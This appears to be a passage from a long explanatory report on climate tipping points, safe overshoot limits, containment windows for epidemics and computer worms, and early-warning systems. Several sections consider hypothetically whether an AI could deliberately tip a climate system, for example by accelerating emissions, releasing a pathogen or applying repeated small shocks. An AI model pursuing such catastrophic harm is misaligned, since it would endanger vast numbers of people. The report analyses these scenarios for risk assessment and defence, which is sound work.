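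Whether one element's collapse tips the next depends largely on how close the next one already was to its threshold. Suppose an element tips when the pressure on it reaches 0.385, and its neighbour's collapse adds 0.1. The element tips if the pressure was already 0.3, but not if it was 0.2. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about chains in which every element is near its threshold, and add that the outcome can depend on which element tips first.

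Whether a cascade occurs also depends on timing. Greenland takes far longer to melt than the AMOC takes to respond. According to *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025), an earlier model found that the way the ice sheet changes while it is tipping affects whether the AMOC tips, so the total amount of meltwater is not enough to predict a cascade.

Earlier work had modelled four tipping elements (Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon) as a network in which each could affect the others. Bdolach and colleagues added two more and let each collapse change the global temperature. This did not change the risk that at least one element would tip, but it made large cascades less likely, mainly because a collapse of the AMOC would cool the planet by about 0.5 °C on average, as would the loss of deep mixing in the seas south of Greenland.

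The result is only as reliable as the links in the network. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review, notes that many network models assumed linear interactions and left out the physics behind them. Bdolach and colleagues also use linear links, and they say they chose one link's maximum strength somewhat arbitrarily. Their model is a reason to doubt that one collapse must lead to all the others, but it can't provide reliable odds.

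### Crossing several thresholds is not a runaway

Some scientists fear that a cascade could move the whole planet into a much hotter state, often called Hothouse Earth. On central estimates from 2022, seven of the nine global tipping elements would warm the planet if they tipped, by roughly 1.7 to 1.9 °C in total. But 1.2 °C of that comes from Arctic winter sea ice and the main East Antarctic ice sheet, which would not tip until the world had warmed by about 6.3 °C and 7.5 °C respectively. The other five add about 0.5 to 0.7 °C.

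This sum leaves out feedbacks that have no threshold, such as the gradual thaw of permafrost, and it assumes that the effects can be added together. But the true total would have to be many times larger to make the planet uninhabitable.

Fang and colleagues give a much higher figure for the Amazon, writing that its loss could add 3 to 4 °C. This seems to be a mistake. Early studies projected that 3 to 4 °C of warming would cause the forest to die back, and Fang's team may have confused the cause with the effect. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that losing 40 percent of the forest would add about 0.1 °C. The whole forest holds at most about 200 billion tonnes of carbon. Releasing all of it would add roughly 0.3 °C, if each tonne caused as much warming as the same paper estimates for permafrost carbon.

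Evidence from the distant past supports the same conclusion. About three million years ago, the world was roughly 2.5 to 4 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and the sea was 5 to 25 metres higher. Greenland, West Antarctica and parts of East Antarctica had probably lost much of their ice. The planet stayed habitable, but there were no coastal cities or rain-dependent farms at the time.

Tipping could still cause enormous suffering without a runaway. According to the University of Exeter report, an AMOC collapse would severely disrupt the world's food and water supplies, and the loss of polar ice would affect hundreds of millions of people. None of the evidence here suggests that these catastrophes would kill everyone.

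### Whether anyone could trigger a collapse on purpose

No AI or person who wanted to start such a change could supply the heat directly. Melting enough ice to raise the sea by 0.4 metres takes about 5 × 10²² joules, or roughly 80 years of the world's current energy use.

Greenhouse gases have far more leverage because they trap energy from the sun. One extra watt for every square metre of the Earth's surface adds more than 25 times as much energy as humanity uses, which explains how people can melt an ice sheet without meaning to. But it has taken billions of people burning fuel for generations to warm the planet by 1.4 °C. An AI that sped up emissions would add to an already large and visible process, and stopping it early would reduce the damage. RAND's scenario of potent industrial gases needs less material but still requires a great deal of manufacturing before the release.

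A much smaller sudden shock can tip a system if decades of slow pressure have already made its valley shallower. In the equation with two valleys, the shock has to move x by 1 when c is 0, by about 0.45 when c is 0.3, and by only about 0.11 when c is 0.38.

Anyone who wanted to tip the AMOC deliberately would need to know how close it is to its threshold, and nobody does, because estimates of that threshold range from 1.4 to 8 °C of warming. One study found that natural fluctuations like today's are unlikely to tip the AMOC unless it is already close to the threshold. Adding fresh water alone would also be impractical, because *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* notes that today's circulation would collapse only with unrealistically large amounts.

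The Amazon is the most exposed to deliberate action, since people have already cleared about 17 percent of it. Until the forest passes its threshold, though, the destruction continues only if people keep clearing land. Clearing another 5 percent would mean felling an area about the size of Italy, which would take many people years, and satellites would detect it. Governments can also stop it, as Brazil showed when it cut deforestation steeply after 2004.

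So a brief act by an AI is very unlikely to tip any of these systems while it is still far from its threshold. It could in theory tip one that is already close, but so could an unusually hot year. In either case, the earlier pressure on the system would be mostly responsible, and reducing that pressure would have been the best chance to prevent it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Self-sustaining processes in the climate can be slow, partial and bounded, but that doesn't mean replicators will be.

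A replicator can start from almost nothing, as myxoma virus did in France, whereas a few tonnes of meltwater have no effect on the Atlantic. A replicator can also start again at full strength in a new place, as a virus can when it reaches another continent. Greenland's melting can affect other ice sheets only by raising the sea or changing the currents, and their response depends on their own conditions.

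Unlike ice sheets, replicators can also evolve, which might make them milder or help them overcome an obstacle. Ice sheets take centuries or millennia to collapse, but an epidemic can spread around the world in months, so the slow pace of ice loss doesn't imply that we would have time to respond to a pathogen.

The limits also differ in kind. Geologists can map the ridge where a glacier's retreat might stop, but nobody yet knows where the spread of a mirror bacterium would stop. The climate evidence makes it reasonable to look for such a limit, but gives no reason to believe it would come before disaster.

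Institutions resemble the climate in some ways. A country's courts or free press may be much harder to rebuild than to keep, which is a form of hysteresis. A society can also break down in one region or industry while the rest keeps working. But researchers can't measure a society's thresholds the way they measure the height of an ice sheet, and they have no equations for societies based on well-tested physics.

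People also react to predictions about themselves. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make it fail. A central bank can sometimes stop the panic just by promising to lend. A forecast that Greenland's ice sheet will collapse affects the ice only if it persuades people to cut their emissions.

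## How much time remains after the threshold is crossed

People may still have time to reverse the change that begins when the pressure on a system crosses a threshold. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary parts of the climate, one fast and one slow, that share a threshold of 2 °C. Warming rises steadily and passes 2 °C in year 50. The fast part tips almost at once, but the slow part hardly changes until warming has passed 2.5 °C and does not finish tipping until about year 100. If the planet cooled soon enough, the slow part might never tip.

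So commitment, the point of no return, can come decades after the threshold is crossed. For systems like these, a short formula gives the time available. Replicators need a different formula, which usually gives a much shorter time.

### The rule for a safe overshoot

An overshoot is a temporary crossing of a threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large and how long an overshoot can be before the system tips. The simplest version uses the fold equation, with a pressure μ that rises, peaks and falls again:

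dx/dt = μ(t) + x², where μ(t) = R − ct²

The threshold is at μ = 0. R here is the peak excess over the threshold, not the reproduction number, and c sets how sharply the pressure reverses.

Suppose the solution is a straight line, x = kt. The left side of the equation is then k, and the right side is R − ct² + k²t². The two sides are equal at all times only if k = R and k² = c, so x = Rt solves the equation when c = R².

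That line separates recovery from collapse. Long before the peak, it runs close to the stable equilibrium, where an undisturbed system would be, and long after the peak it runs close to the unstable equilibrium, the ridge between the two valleys. If the pressure reverses more sharply than this, so that c is greater than R², the system returns to its original state, but if c is less than R², it collapses.

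The pressure is above the threshold for a time T = 2√(R/c). On the dividing line c = R², so T = 2/√R, or:

R·T² = 4

An overshoot is safe if R·T² is below 4, where R is the peak excess over the threshold and T is the time spent above it. The pressure can stay above the threshold for less than 20 units of time if the peak excess is 0.01, and less than 10 if it is 0.04. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the tolerable excess to a quarter.

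Bringing the pressure back to the threshold is not always enough to prevent collapse. At the threshold, μ is zero and dx/dt = x², so the system is still moving towards collapse. Once x has passed zero, the system can turn back only if the pressure keeps falling.

### From the equation to years

To apply the rule to a real system, researchers need to know how quickly the system responds. One measure is its recovery time τ, the time it takes to undo about two-thirds of a small disturbance. Suppose the pressure finally settles at a distance m below the threshold. In the fold equation, the recovery time there is 1/(2√m), and the rule becomes:

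(R/m) × (T/τ)² < 16

If warming peaks as far above the threshold as it later settles below, R/m is 1, and the overshoot can last up to four recovery times. That would be 40 years for a system that recovers in 10 years, and 400 years for one that recovers in 100.

Ritchie and colleagues tested their rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which pollution can shut the monsoon down by reflecting more sunlight away from India. The region reflects about 47 percent of sunlight, and the threshold is about 53 percent. The monsoon survives an overshoot of about 30 years if reflectivity peaks half a percentage point above the threshold, but only about 15 years if it peaks 2 points above. This matches the rule's prediction that quadrupling the excess halves the survivable overshoot time.

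The rule assumes that the overshoot is small and slow compared with the system's response, and that the pressure follows a roughly symmetrical curve. It also leaves out random disturbances, which can tip a system even if the pressure never reaches the threshold. Lohmann notes that fast change can also tip some systems below their thresholds, so a short overshoot isn't automatically safe. Using the rule also requires knowing where the threshold is. If Greenland's threshold could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.4 °C, nobody can say whether the world is above it yet, or for how long it has been.

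In practice, the most important assumption is that someone can bring the pressure down. Cutting emissions to zero would roughly stop the warming, but cooling the planet within a few centuries would also require removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight. In their 2021 paper, Ritchie and colleagues accept that the fast cooling in some of their scenarios may be beyond available technology. The outcome could then become unavoidable even before the threshold is crossed, if warming has too much momentum for anyone to stop and reverse it in time.

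### Simulated overshoots

The same paper applied the idea to simple models of four parts of the climate. In the model of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), the threshold was 4 °C of warming. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the circulation collapsed. When warming peaked at 6 °C but settled in 1,150 years, the circulation weakened sharply and then recovered, because the overshoot was shorter.

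No single overshoot limit suits every system. In one modelled scenario, warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to return to 1.5 °C. The ice cap disappeared, but the Amazon was unharmed because warming never reached the forest's threshold. In another, warming peaked at 5 °C and returned in 120 years. That was quick enough to save the ice cap, but the forest died back.

Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, used two much more detailed models. The threshold for losing the whole sheet was 1.7 °C of global warming in one model and 2.3 °C in the other. In their first set of experiments, warming peaked in 2100 and the planet then cooled for a century. Because the ice responds so slowly, Greenland added less than a metre to sea level in the long term if warming was down to 1.5 °C by 2200, even when the peak was above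 6 °C.

This is encouraging about ice but much less so about policy, because reducing warming from 6 °C to 1.5 °C would mean removing roughly 10 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, if each tonne removed cools the planet as much as each tonne emitted warms it. Over a century, that is 100 billion tonnes a year, about two and a half times current human emissions.

In a second set of experiments, warming fell to 0.5 °C over periods of 100 to 10,000 years, and more ice was lost when the cooling was slower. When cooling took less than 500 years, the ice sheet lost enough ice to raise the sea by around half a metre before it began to regrow. When it took 1,000 years, the rise stayed below 1.25 metres. When it took 10,000 years, the whole ice sheet could melt, raising the sea by about 7 metres, before it grew back.

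The two models differed on whether the ice would always return. In one, it regrew to whatever size the final temperature could support. In the other, once the ice had melted completely, it did not fully regrow unless the temperature fell more than about half a degree below the threshold. Even an overshoot from which the ice fully recovers can be a disaster for people, because it can leave cities under water for several thousand years.

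### Overshoots in connected systems

Wunderling, Winkelmann and colleagues (2023) ran about 4.5 million simulations of four linked climate tipping elements (Greenland, West Antarctica, the AMOC and the Amazon) in *Global warming overshoots increase risks of climate tipping cascades*. They varied the peak temperature, the final temperature and the time between them (100 to 1,000 years). They also varied the thresholds and the strength of the links, because nobody knows the true values.

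At least one element tipped in about 37 percent of simulations with peak warming of 2 °C, and in 74 percent with a peak of 4 °C. The increase came mostly from the faster elements. The AMOC's risk of tipping roughly doubled, from 25 to 51 percent, while Greenland's rose only from 14 to 16 percent.

The final temperature mattered even more. If warming settled at 1.5 °C or above, the risk that at least one element would tip was over a third, however brief the overshoot. Even in the mildest scenario that settled at 1 °C, which peaked at 2 °C and returned within a century, the risk was 15 percent. With a peak of 2.5 °C, the overshoot itself caused only about 9 percent of tipping events. The rest happened because the final temperature was above an element's threshold, so a shorter overshoot would not have prevented them.

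These percentages are not forecasts, because Wunderling's team assumed that all four elements have tipping points, and much of the risk reflects uncertainty about where those are. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful.

The two studies also differ on how quickly the AMOC responds. The 2021 paper counts it as a slow element that can survive centuries above its threshold, while Wunderling and colleagues count it as a fast one that takes between 15 and 300 years to collapse. Since the allowed time is proportional to the recovery time, a circulation that responds five times faster can survive an overshoot of the same size for only a fifth as long. The longer estimate comes from a model with one equation, so relying on it would be unwise.

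One collapsing element can also cause an overshoot in another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to pairs in which a slow element affects a faster one. In its model of the Greenland ice sheet and the AMOC, meltwater never pushes the AMOC past its threshold if the ice sheet takes more than about 2,355 years to collapse. If the collapse takes between about 1,810 and 2,355 years, the AMOC crosses its threshold but recovers as the melting slows. If the ice sheet collapses faster than that, the AMOC collapses too. The paper's central estimate of Greenland's collapse time is long enough to avoid any overshoot.

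The rule worked less well when the AMOC affected the Amazon. In the model, the collapsing current briefly drops below its final strength, so the Amazon gets its least rain for a limited time. The rule assumes a symmetrical overshoot, but the current weakens and recovers at very different speeds. Sinet and colleagues found that the forest sometimes collapsed even though the overshoot counted as safe under the rule.

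Other recent work also supports keeping overshoots short. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, found that limiting the time above 1.5 °C would considerably reduce the risk of tipping. ICCI's *Every Increment of Warming Above 1.5°C Increases the Risk* (2024) summarises a study that found higher and longer overshoots more dangerous even if warming returned to 1.5 °C by 2300. (ICCI is the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, a network that works on snow and ice.)

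### The containment window for a replicator

An epidemic is past its threshold from the first case, and there is no outside pressure to remove. Responders have only the containment window, the time between detecting the outbreak and the point where it is too large to contain. If the outbreak grows at a steady rate, then:

containment window = doubling time × log₂(size at commitment / size at detection)

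The logarithm is the number of times the outbreak can double before it is too late to contain it. Suppose cases double every three days, health officials notice the outbreak at 1,000 cases, and they can no longer contain it at 1,000,000, perhaps because nobody could trace that many contacts. The outbreak has to double about ten times to grow that much, so the window is about 30 days.

Detecting the outbreak at 100 cases would add about 10 days, as would building enough capacity to contain 10 million cases. Slowing the spread adds more time because it lengthens every remaining doubling. If cases doubled every six days instead of every three, the window would be 60 days.

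Responders also lose part of the window to their own delays. If laboratories take 7 days to confirm the disease, governments take 7 days to agree on a response, and the measures take 10 days to work, only 6 of the 30 days are left. If cases doubled every 2 days, the window would be 20 days and the same response would take effect 4 days too late.

The formula is only a rough guide. Growth usually slows as an epidemic spreads, which lengthens the window. But officials usually count only some of the cases. If they have found 1,000 and the true number is 8,000, the outbreak has doubled three more times than they think, and they have nine fewer days than they calculated.

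Commitment also depends on which outcome people are trying to prevent. An outbreak that is too large to stamp out may still be small enough for a country to avoid most of the deaths. Suppose each case infects two others, three days apart, and people then cut their contacts by 60 percent. Each case now infects 0.8 others on average, so the epidemic shrinks, but more slowly than it grew. Growing from 1,000 daily cases to 1,000,000 takes about 30 days, and getting back to 1,000 takes about 93. Each three-day delay in starting the restrictions doubles the number of cases and adds more than nine days of restrictions.

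The window can also be negative, if an outbreak passes the point of commitment before anyone detects it. Slow growth lengthens the window only if people detect the outbreak before that point. Suppose a mirror bacterium doubles once a month in soil, nobody can remove it once there are a billion cells (about a milligram), and nobody notices it until there are a million times as many. It would have doubled about 20 times by then, so people would find it about 20 months too late.

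### Comparing the windows

The windows for the ice sheet and the ocean circulation start when the pressure crosses the threshold. The windows for the epidemic and the computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) start at detection and are calculated by assuming thousandfold growth before commitment. The doubling times are illustrative.

| System | Pace | Time available | What people have to do in that time |
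|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Collapses over 1,000 to 15,000 years | Centuries | Cool the planet to well below the threshold |
| Atlantic circulation | Collapses over 15 to 300 years | Decades to centuries, depending on the model | Cool the planet to well below the threshold |
| Epidemic | Doubles every 3 days | About 30 days | Bring each case below one new infection |
| Fast computer worm | Doubles every 10 seconds | About 100 seconds | Nothing by hand; automatic defences have to block the copies |

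A worm at this pace could spread from 100 machines to 100,000 before an engineer finished reading the first alert. Deciding how to respond takes longer than that, so people have to decide beforehand.

The systems also differ in what a late response can achieve. If an AI had spent years driving up emissions, people might still save the ice sheet long after it crossed its threshold by cooling the planet within a few centuries. If the AI had released a pathogen, responders could not undo the release and could only try to limit the spread by isolating patients, vaccinating people or closing borders.

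The three views of AI risk disagree on this point. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues can accept that 30 days is too short to stop a pandemic, because it may still be long enough for an island to close its ports. For them, the threshold that matters is the death of the last isolated community. On the view that a single release can be enough, closed ports would not help, and the time to respond might run out before anyone knew it had started.

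When institutions keep the crisis going, the time to respond ranges from minutes to decades. Soviet planners expected to have 14 minutes, while people might lose influence to AI gradually over decades. Decades would leave time for a late response, as they do after an ice sheet crosses its threshold, but only if competitors could agree to remove the pressure driving the loss.

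## What early-warning systems can and cannot detect

"Early warning" can mean detecting that a system has become fragile, that somebody is preparing to do harm, or that a process is already spreading. An ocean current that takes longer to recover from each storm has become more fragile, but it may stay that way for decades without collapsing. An unfamiliar virus in a city's sewage means that the trigger has already happened, and it may be too late to contain the virus. Measuring oceans or sewage won't reveal preparations for harm, so investigators have to watch people and AI systems.

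### Slower recovery near a threshold

As the pressure on a system approaches a threshold, the forces that return the system to its current state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down. Researchers can measure it in an ocean without creating disturbances themselves, because the weather constantly creates them.

Suppose random noise of strength σ keeps pushing a system away from its resting state, and the system returns at a recovery rate λ. (This is 1 divided by the recovery time that sets the limit on a safe overshoot.) For measurements taken a time Δt apart:

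lag-one autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it, and variance measures how widely the measurements spread. If the recovery rate λ falls from 1 per year to 0.1 per year, the autocorrelation of yearly measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold.

Much of this change happens near the threshold. In the fold equation, the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. A system that has covered three-quarters of the distance still recovers at half its original rate, and the rate falls to a tenth only at 99 percent.

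Variance and autocorrelation can also rise for other reasons. Variance increases if storms get stronger, because that raises σ. Autocorrelation increases if the weather becomes more persistent, even if the ocean recovers as quickly as ever.

### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

Scientists have measured the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) continuously only since 2004. For earlier decades they rely on indirect signs of its strength, called "fingerprints". The most common one is the temperature of the sea south of Greenland, which should fall relative to the rest of the ocean when the current brings less heat.

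Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, examined eight fingerprints of the circulation, four based on temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. Variance, autocorrelation and a recovery rate corrected for changes in the noise pointed towards lower stability in almost all of them. The recovery rate, which is negative and reaches zero at the threshold for collapse, rose from near −1 to near 0 over the last century.

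Climate models gave much less support. The recovery of the simulated current slowed significantly in six of 15 models, and that of the temperature fingerprint in three, but no model showed both. Boers suspects that the models make the current too stable. Alternatively, the fingerprint may not track the current's stability very well.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate when the circulation would collapse. They fitted a fold equation to sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020, assumed that the pressure on the circulation had risen at a constant rate since 1924, and projected that rise forward to the threshold. Their best estimate was 2065, with a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, though with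 medium confidence.

The estimated date of collapse depends heavily on how researchers remove global warming from the record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the change in the global average sea temperature, because they calculated that this best matched other estimates of the current. Subtracting the change only once moves the best estimate to 2123 and the range to 2075 to 2288. They acknowledge that their range assumes the model is approximately correct, and that the collapse might be only partial.

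A short record adds uncertainty. The standard error of a variance measured over T years is about √(2/(λT)) times the variance, where λ is the rate at which the system recovers from disturbances. With 50 years of data, that is 20 percent of the variance when λ is 1 per year and 63 percent when λ is 0.1. Recovery slows as the system nears the threshold, so the same number of years contains fewer independent fluctuations and the estimate becomes less precise.

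Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the dating method on a simulated system that had no threshold but whose noise became more persistent over time. The method predicted a collapse in every run. They then applied it to real data, using three reconstructions of sea temperature and several fingerprints. The predicted dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and in some cases the method found no collapse.

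Part of the problem is that ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century. The methods that fill the gaps tend to smooth the data, so the early record shows less variability than the ocean had, and variance seems to rise later. Of the datasets that Ben-Yami's team compared, only the one behind the 2065 estimate showed variance rising over the whole period, and at least part of that rise was artificial.

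The evidence for lower stability is more reliable than the evidence for any collapse date. *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints* (Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues, 2023) found that signs of critical slowing down in the North Atlantic, which indicate lower stability, remained significant after allowing for gaps and errors in the data. With the same allowances, the possible collapse dates range from 2050 to infinity.

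Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues, including both Boers and Ben-Yami, found in *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) that the usual temperature fingerprints mix the AMOC with the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland that may have its own threshold. In five climate models, those fingerprints could not reproduce the changes in either current's recovery rate.

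The team built new fingerprints that separate the two currents. These worked better, but the correlation between the AMOC's estimated and true recovery rates still ranged from 0.18 in one model to 0.74 in another. Applied to real sea temperatures, the new fingerprints did not confirm that the AMOC had weakened substantially in recent decades, though they did not rule out a loss of stability. The signals from 2021 are therefore still some evidence that the North Atlantic has become less stable, but it is much less clear that they come from the AMOC.

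### Signals from the physics of the current

Other researchers look for changes linked to the feedback that would drive a collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed watching how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. If it normally carries fresh water out, a weaker current leaves more behind, which weakens the current further. In their simulation, a minimum in this transport gave warning of the collapse. Reconstructions that combine observations with models suggest the real AMOC is on the way to tipping.

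A later simulation produced a more visible sign. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) found that the simulated Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, gradually shifted north and then jumped 219 kilometres in two years. The simulated AMOC collapsed a few decades later. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the real Gulf Stream there since 1993. Such a jump would be easy to detect, but the evidence that it would precede a collapse comes from one simulation.

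Statistical signals can take much longer to detect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that such signals gave up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

Critical slowing down is appealing partly because it should appear in many different systems, so scientists can look for it without a realistic model of the ocean. But because it is so general, even a genuine signal does not show whether a large collapse or only a minor rearrangement is coming. Scientists need a realistic model to find out, a difficulty Lohmann calls a catch-22.

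Detection also depends on what researchers measure. In several models, the strength of the AMOC shows no warning sign before the circulation collapses. Observed variability is rising in some places and falling nearby, so researchers who search enough places will probably find a signal somewhere. Lohmann calls this view deliberately pessimistic and thinks the signals could still count as evidence if theory, models and observations all agreed.

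*Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes two real transitions from a wet to a dry climate in Africa, about 6,000 and 379,000 years ago. In both cases, the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years beforehand, with extreme episodes lasting 20 to 80 years. This is encouraging for early warning, but two cases that ended in a transition cannot show how often a climate flickers and then settles down again.

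### Slow drift, shocks and fast change

A system can tip through slow drift, a sudden shock or a fast change in conditions. Critical slowing down comes from the theory of slow drift, and Hastings and colleagues note that existing warning methods address almost only slow drift.

A shock can come without warning. Hastings and colleagues give the example of the object that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and changed the climate enough to contribute to a mass extinction. No study of climate fluctuations in the preceding century would have predicted the impact.

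Fang and colleagues explain that the usual formulas also fail for fast change because they assume the system stays close to its resting state. Rapidly changing pressure can delay the warning of an ordinary threshold. In a simulation by Lohmann, variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before the system collapsed, long after the pressure had crossed the threshold.

A deliberate trigger would act like a shock. The fluctuations of a forest or an ocean would not reveal that someone was about to attack it, but they might show how small an attack would be enough to tip it. In the equation with two valleys, for example, the threshold is at a pressure of about 0.385.

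| Pressure | Recovery rate | Smallest sudden shock that tips the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

In such a system, the recovery rate and the size of the shock needed to tip it fall almost in proportion. If scientists found that the recovery rate had fallen by 90 percent, they could infer that a shock about a tenth as large would now tip the system. This inference is less reliable in real systems. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that recovery can also slow because a valley has widened, even in a system that has only one valley and cannot tip.

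Slow recovery also makes repeated shocks more dangerous, because each one arrives before the effects of the last have faded. In the simple noisy system, equal shocks once a year build up to at most 1.6 times the size of a single shock if the recovery rate λ is 1 per year, and to about 10.5 times if λ is 0.1. An AI that could keep acting might therefore tip a fragile system with shocks that would each be harmless alone.

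There can be a similar warning for diseases when the reproduction number R rises slowly towards 1, for example because fewer parents vaccinate their children. Each imported case then starts a cluster that averages 1/(1 − R) cases in total, or 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. Health officials who see the clusters getting larger have time to vaccinate more people before R passes 1. There is no such warning for a new pathogen to which nobody is immune, because R may be above 1 from the first case.

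### What machine learning adds

Deep learning, in which a neural network learns patterns from many examples, could help with some of these problems. According to Hastings and colleagues, it can handle systems that change on several timescales without needing their equations, and can identify the spatial patterns most responsible for an approaching collapse. It has also shown promise in predicting tipping caused by fast change.

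Neural networks need many examples, but scientists have good records of few real collapses, so they often train the networks on simulations. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* describes a network trained only on a simple model of magnetism. The network often beat the conventional indicators on real and simulated climate data, which suggests that some warning patterns carry over from one kind of system to another.

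Other methods have had narrower tests. *Tipping detection using climate networks* (Moinat, Kasparian and Brunetti, 2024) describes a method that links places whose temperatures rise and fall together, without using a neural network. As the climate tipped, more places became linked, and the pattern showed where the change was developing. The test used a simulated planet covered entirely by an ocean 3,000 metres deep. Real continents, ice sheets and gaps in the data could make the method less reliable.

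Nobody can fully check a forecast of an AMOC collapse until it happens or fails to happen. A network trained on simulations from climate models may also learn the models' mistakes. If the models all make the AMOC too stable, testing the network on more of their simulations will not reveal the error.

### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most disease tests look for a known pathogen. Untargeted sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers' noses, so it can detect a virus nobody has thought to test for. A computer can compare the sequenced fragments with known viruses and flag any that contain unexpected pieces. It can also look for unfamiliar fragments that become more common week after week, as the genetic material of a spreading pathogen would.

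Sewage testing can monitor a whole city without anyone having to see a doctor, but most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless microbes. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city is infected with a virus, one fragment in ten million comes from that virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 100 from the virus. When only 0.01 percent of the city is infected, it will find about one, which is hard to distinguish from contamination.

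The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which develops sewage monitoring, estimated in *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* (2024) that a system costing about $1.5 million a year would detect an engineered virus before it had infected 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas. The estimate, which the Observatory called a best guess, assumed that people would shed the virus as they shed the one that causes COVID-19. It would not apply to a virus that reaches sewage in much smaller amounts.

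In a region of 10 million people, 0.2 percent is 20,000 infections. If infections double every three days and nobody can contain the outbreak once it reaches a million, governments have about 17 days to contain it. If transporting, sequencing and analysing the samples takes a week, 10 days remain. Governments in the earlier example needed 17 days to agree on measures and make them work, so they would be a week too late.

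Sequencing ten times as many fragments lets a laboratory find the virus when about a tenth as many people are infected. If infections double every three days, that gains only about 10 days, so faster processing might be a better use of the money.

Travellers' samples can reveal an outbreak in a country that does little sequencing of its own. If one arriving passenger in a thousand is infected, 1,000 swabs have a 63 percent chance of including at least one from an infected person, and 3,000 have a 95 percent chance. Detecting a new virus in those swabs also requires an untargeted test. An early US airport programme found new variants of the COVID-19 virus, but it would have missed a new virus of another kind because it sequenced only the swabs that had first tested positive for COVID-19.

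Mirror bacteria would be even harder to detect. Ordinary sequencing relies on enzymes that fit natural DNA and would not work on its mirror image, so laboratories would need other methods. They would also have to sample soil and water far from cities, where a mirror bacterium might spread without infecting anyone at first.

### Fast pandemics and silent ones

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt distinguishes two kinds of pandemic that someone might cause deliberately. A "wildfire" pandemic spreads so fast and kills so many people that essential workers stop coming to work, and food supplies, power and policing fail. A "stealth" pandemic spreads widely before people become seriously ill. HIV, which arose naturally, spread this way, and doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981, after the virus had been spreading among people for decades.

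In a wildfire pandemic, hospitals would soon notice the outbreak. Sequencing could identify the pathogen and might gain a few days, but no warning could come early enough for factories to make protective equipment for everyone who needs it. Esvelt therefore wants governments to give essential workers good protective equipment beforehand and to install ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air.

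Early detection matters much more in a stealth pandemic, because without it the outbreak may go unnoticed until a large part of the population is infected. If infections double once a month, they take more than five months to grow from 20,000 to a million, so a week's delay in the laboratory hardly matters. Ten times as much sequencing would detect the outbreak about 100 days earlier, compared with about 10 days in a faster-spreading pandemic. But somebody would have to persuade governments to act against a disease that had not yet made anyone seriously ill.

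Whether a pathogen spreads unnoticed matters for the view that a single release can be enough to cause extinction. A stealth pathogen could infect people on remote islands before they knew they had a reason to close their ports. RAND's case against extinction depends partly on isolation, which works much better against a disease that people detect before it reaches them.

### False alarms and slow responses

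A system that tests often will produce false alarms even if it is very accurate. If it checks 100 cities every week and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of a thousand, it will produce about five false alarms a year. If a dangerous new pathogen causes an outbreak once every 20 years, officials will see about 100 false alarms for each real outbreak.

Laboratories can remove most false alarms by testing a second sample. If the errors are independent, both tests will be wrong only once in a million checks, or about once in 190 years. But the errors may share a cause, such as a contaminated chemical or a mistake in a database. A real outbreak also keeps growing while the laboratory runs the second test.

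The Nucleic Acid Observatory ran its software on 35 billion pairs of sequence fragments from sewage and got 14 alerts. Thirteen were false positives that were easy to rule out, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. This suggests that false alarms can be few enough to manage, though it does not show that the system would catch a dangerous virus.

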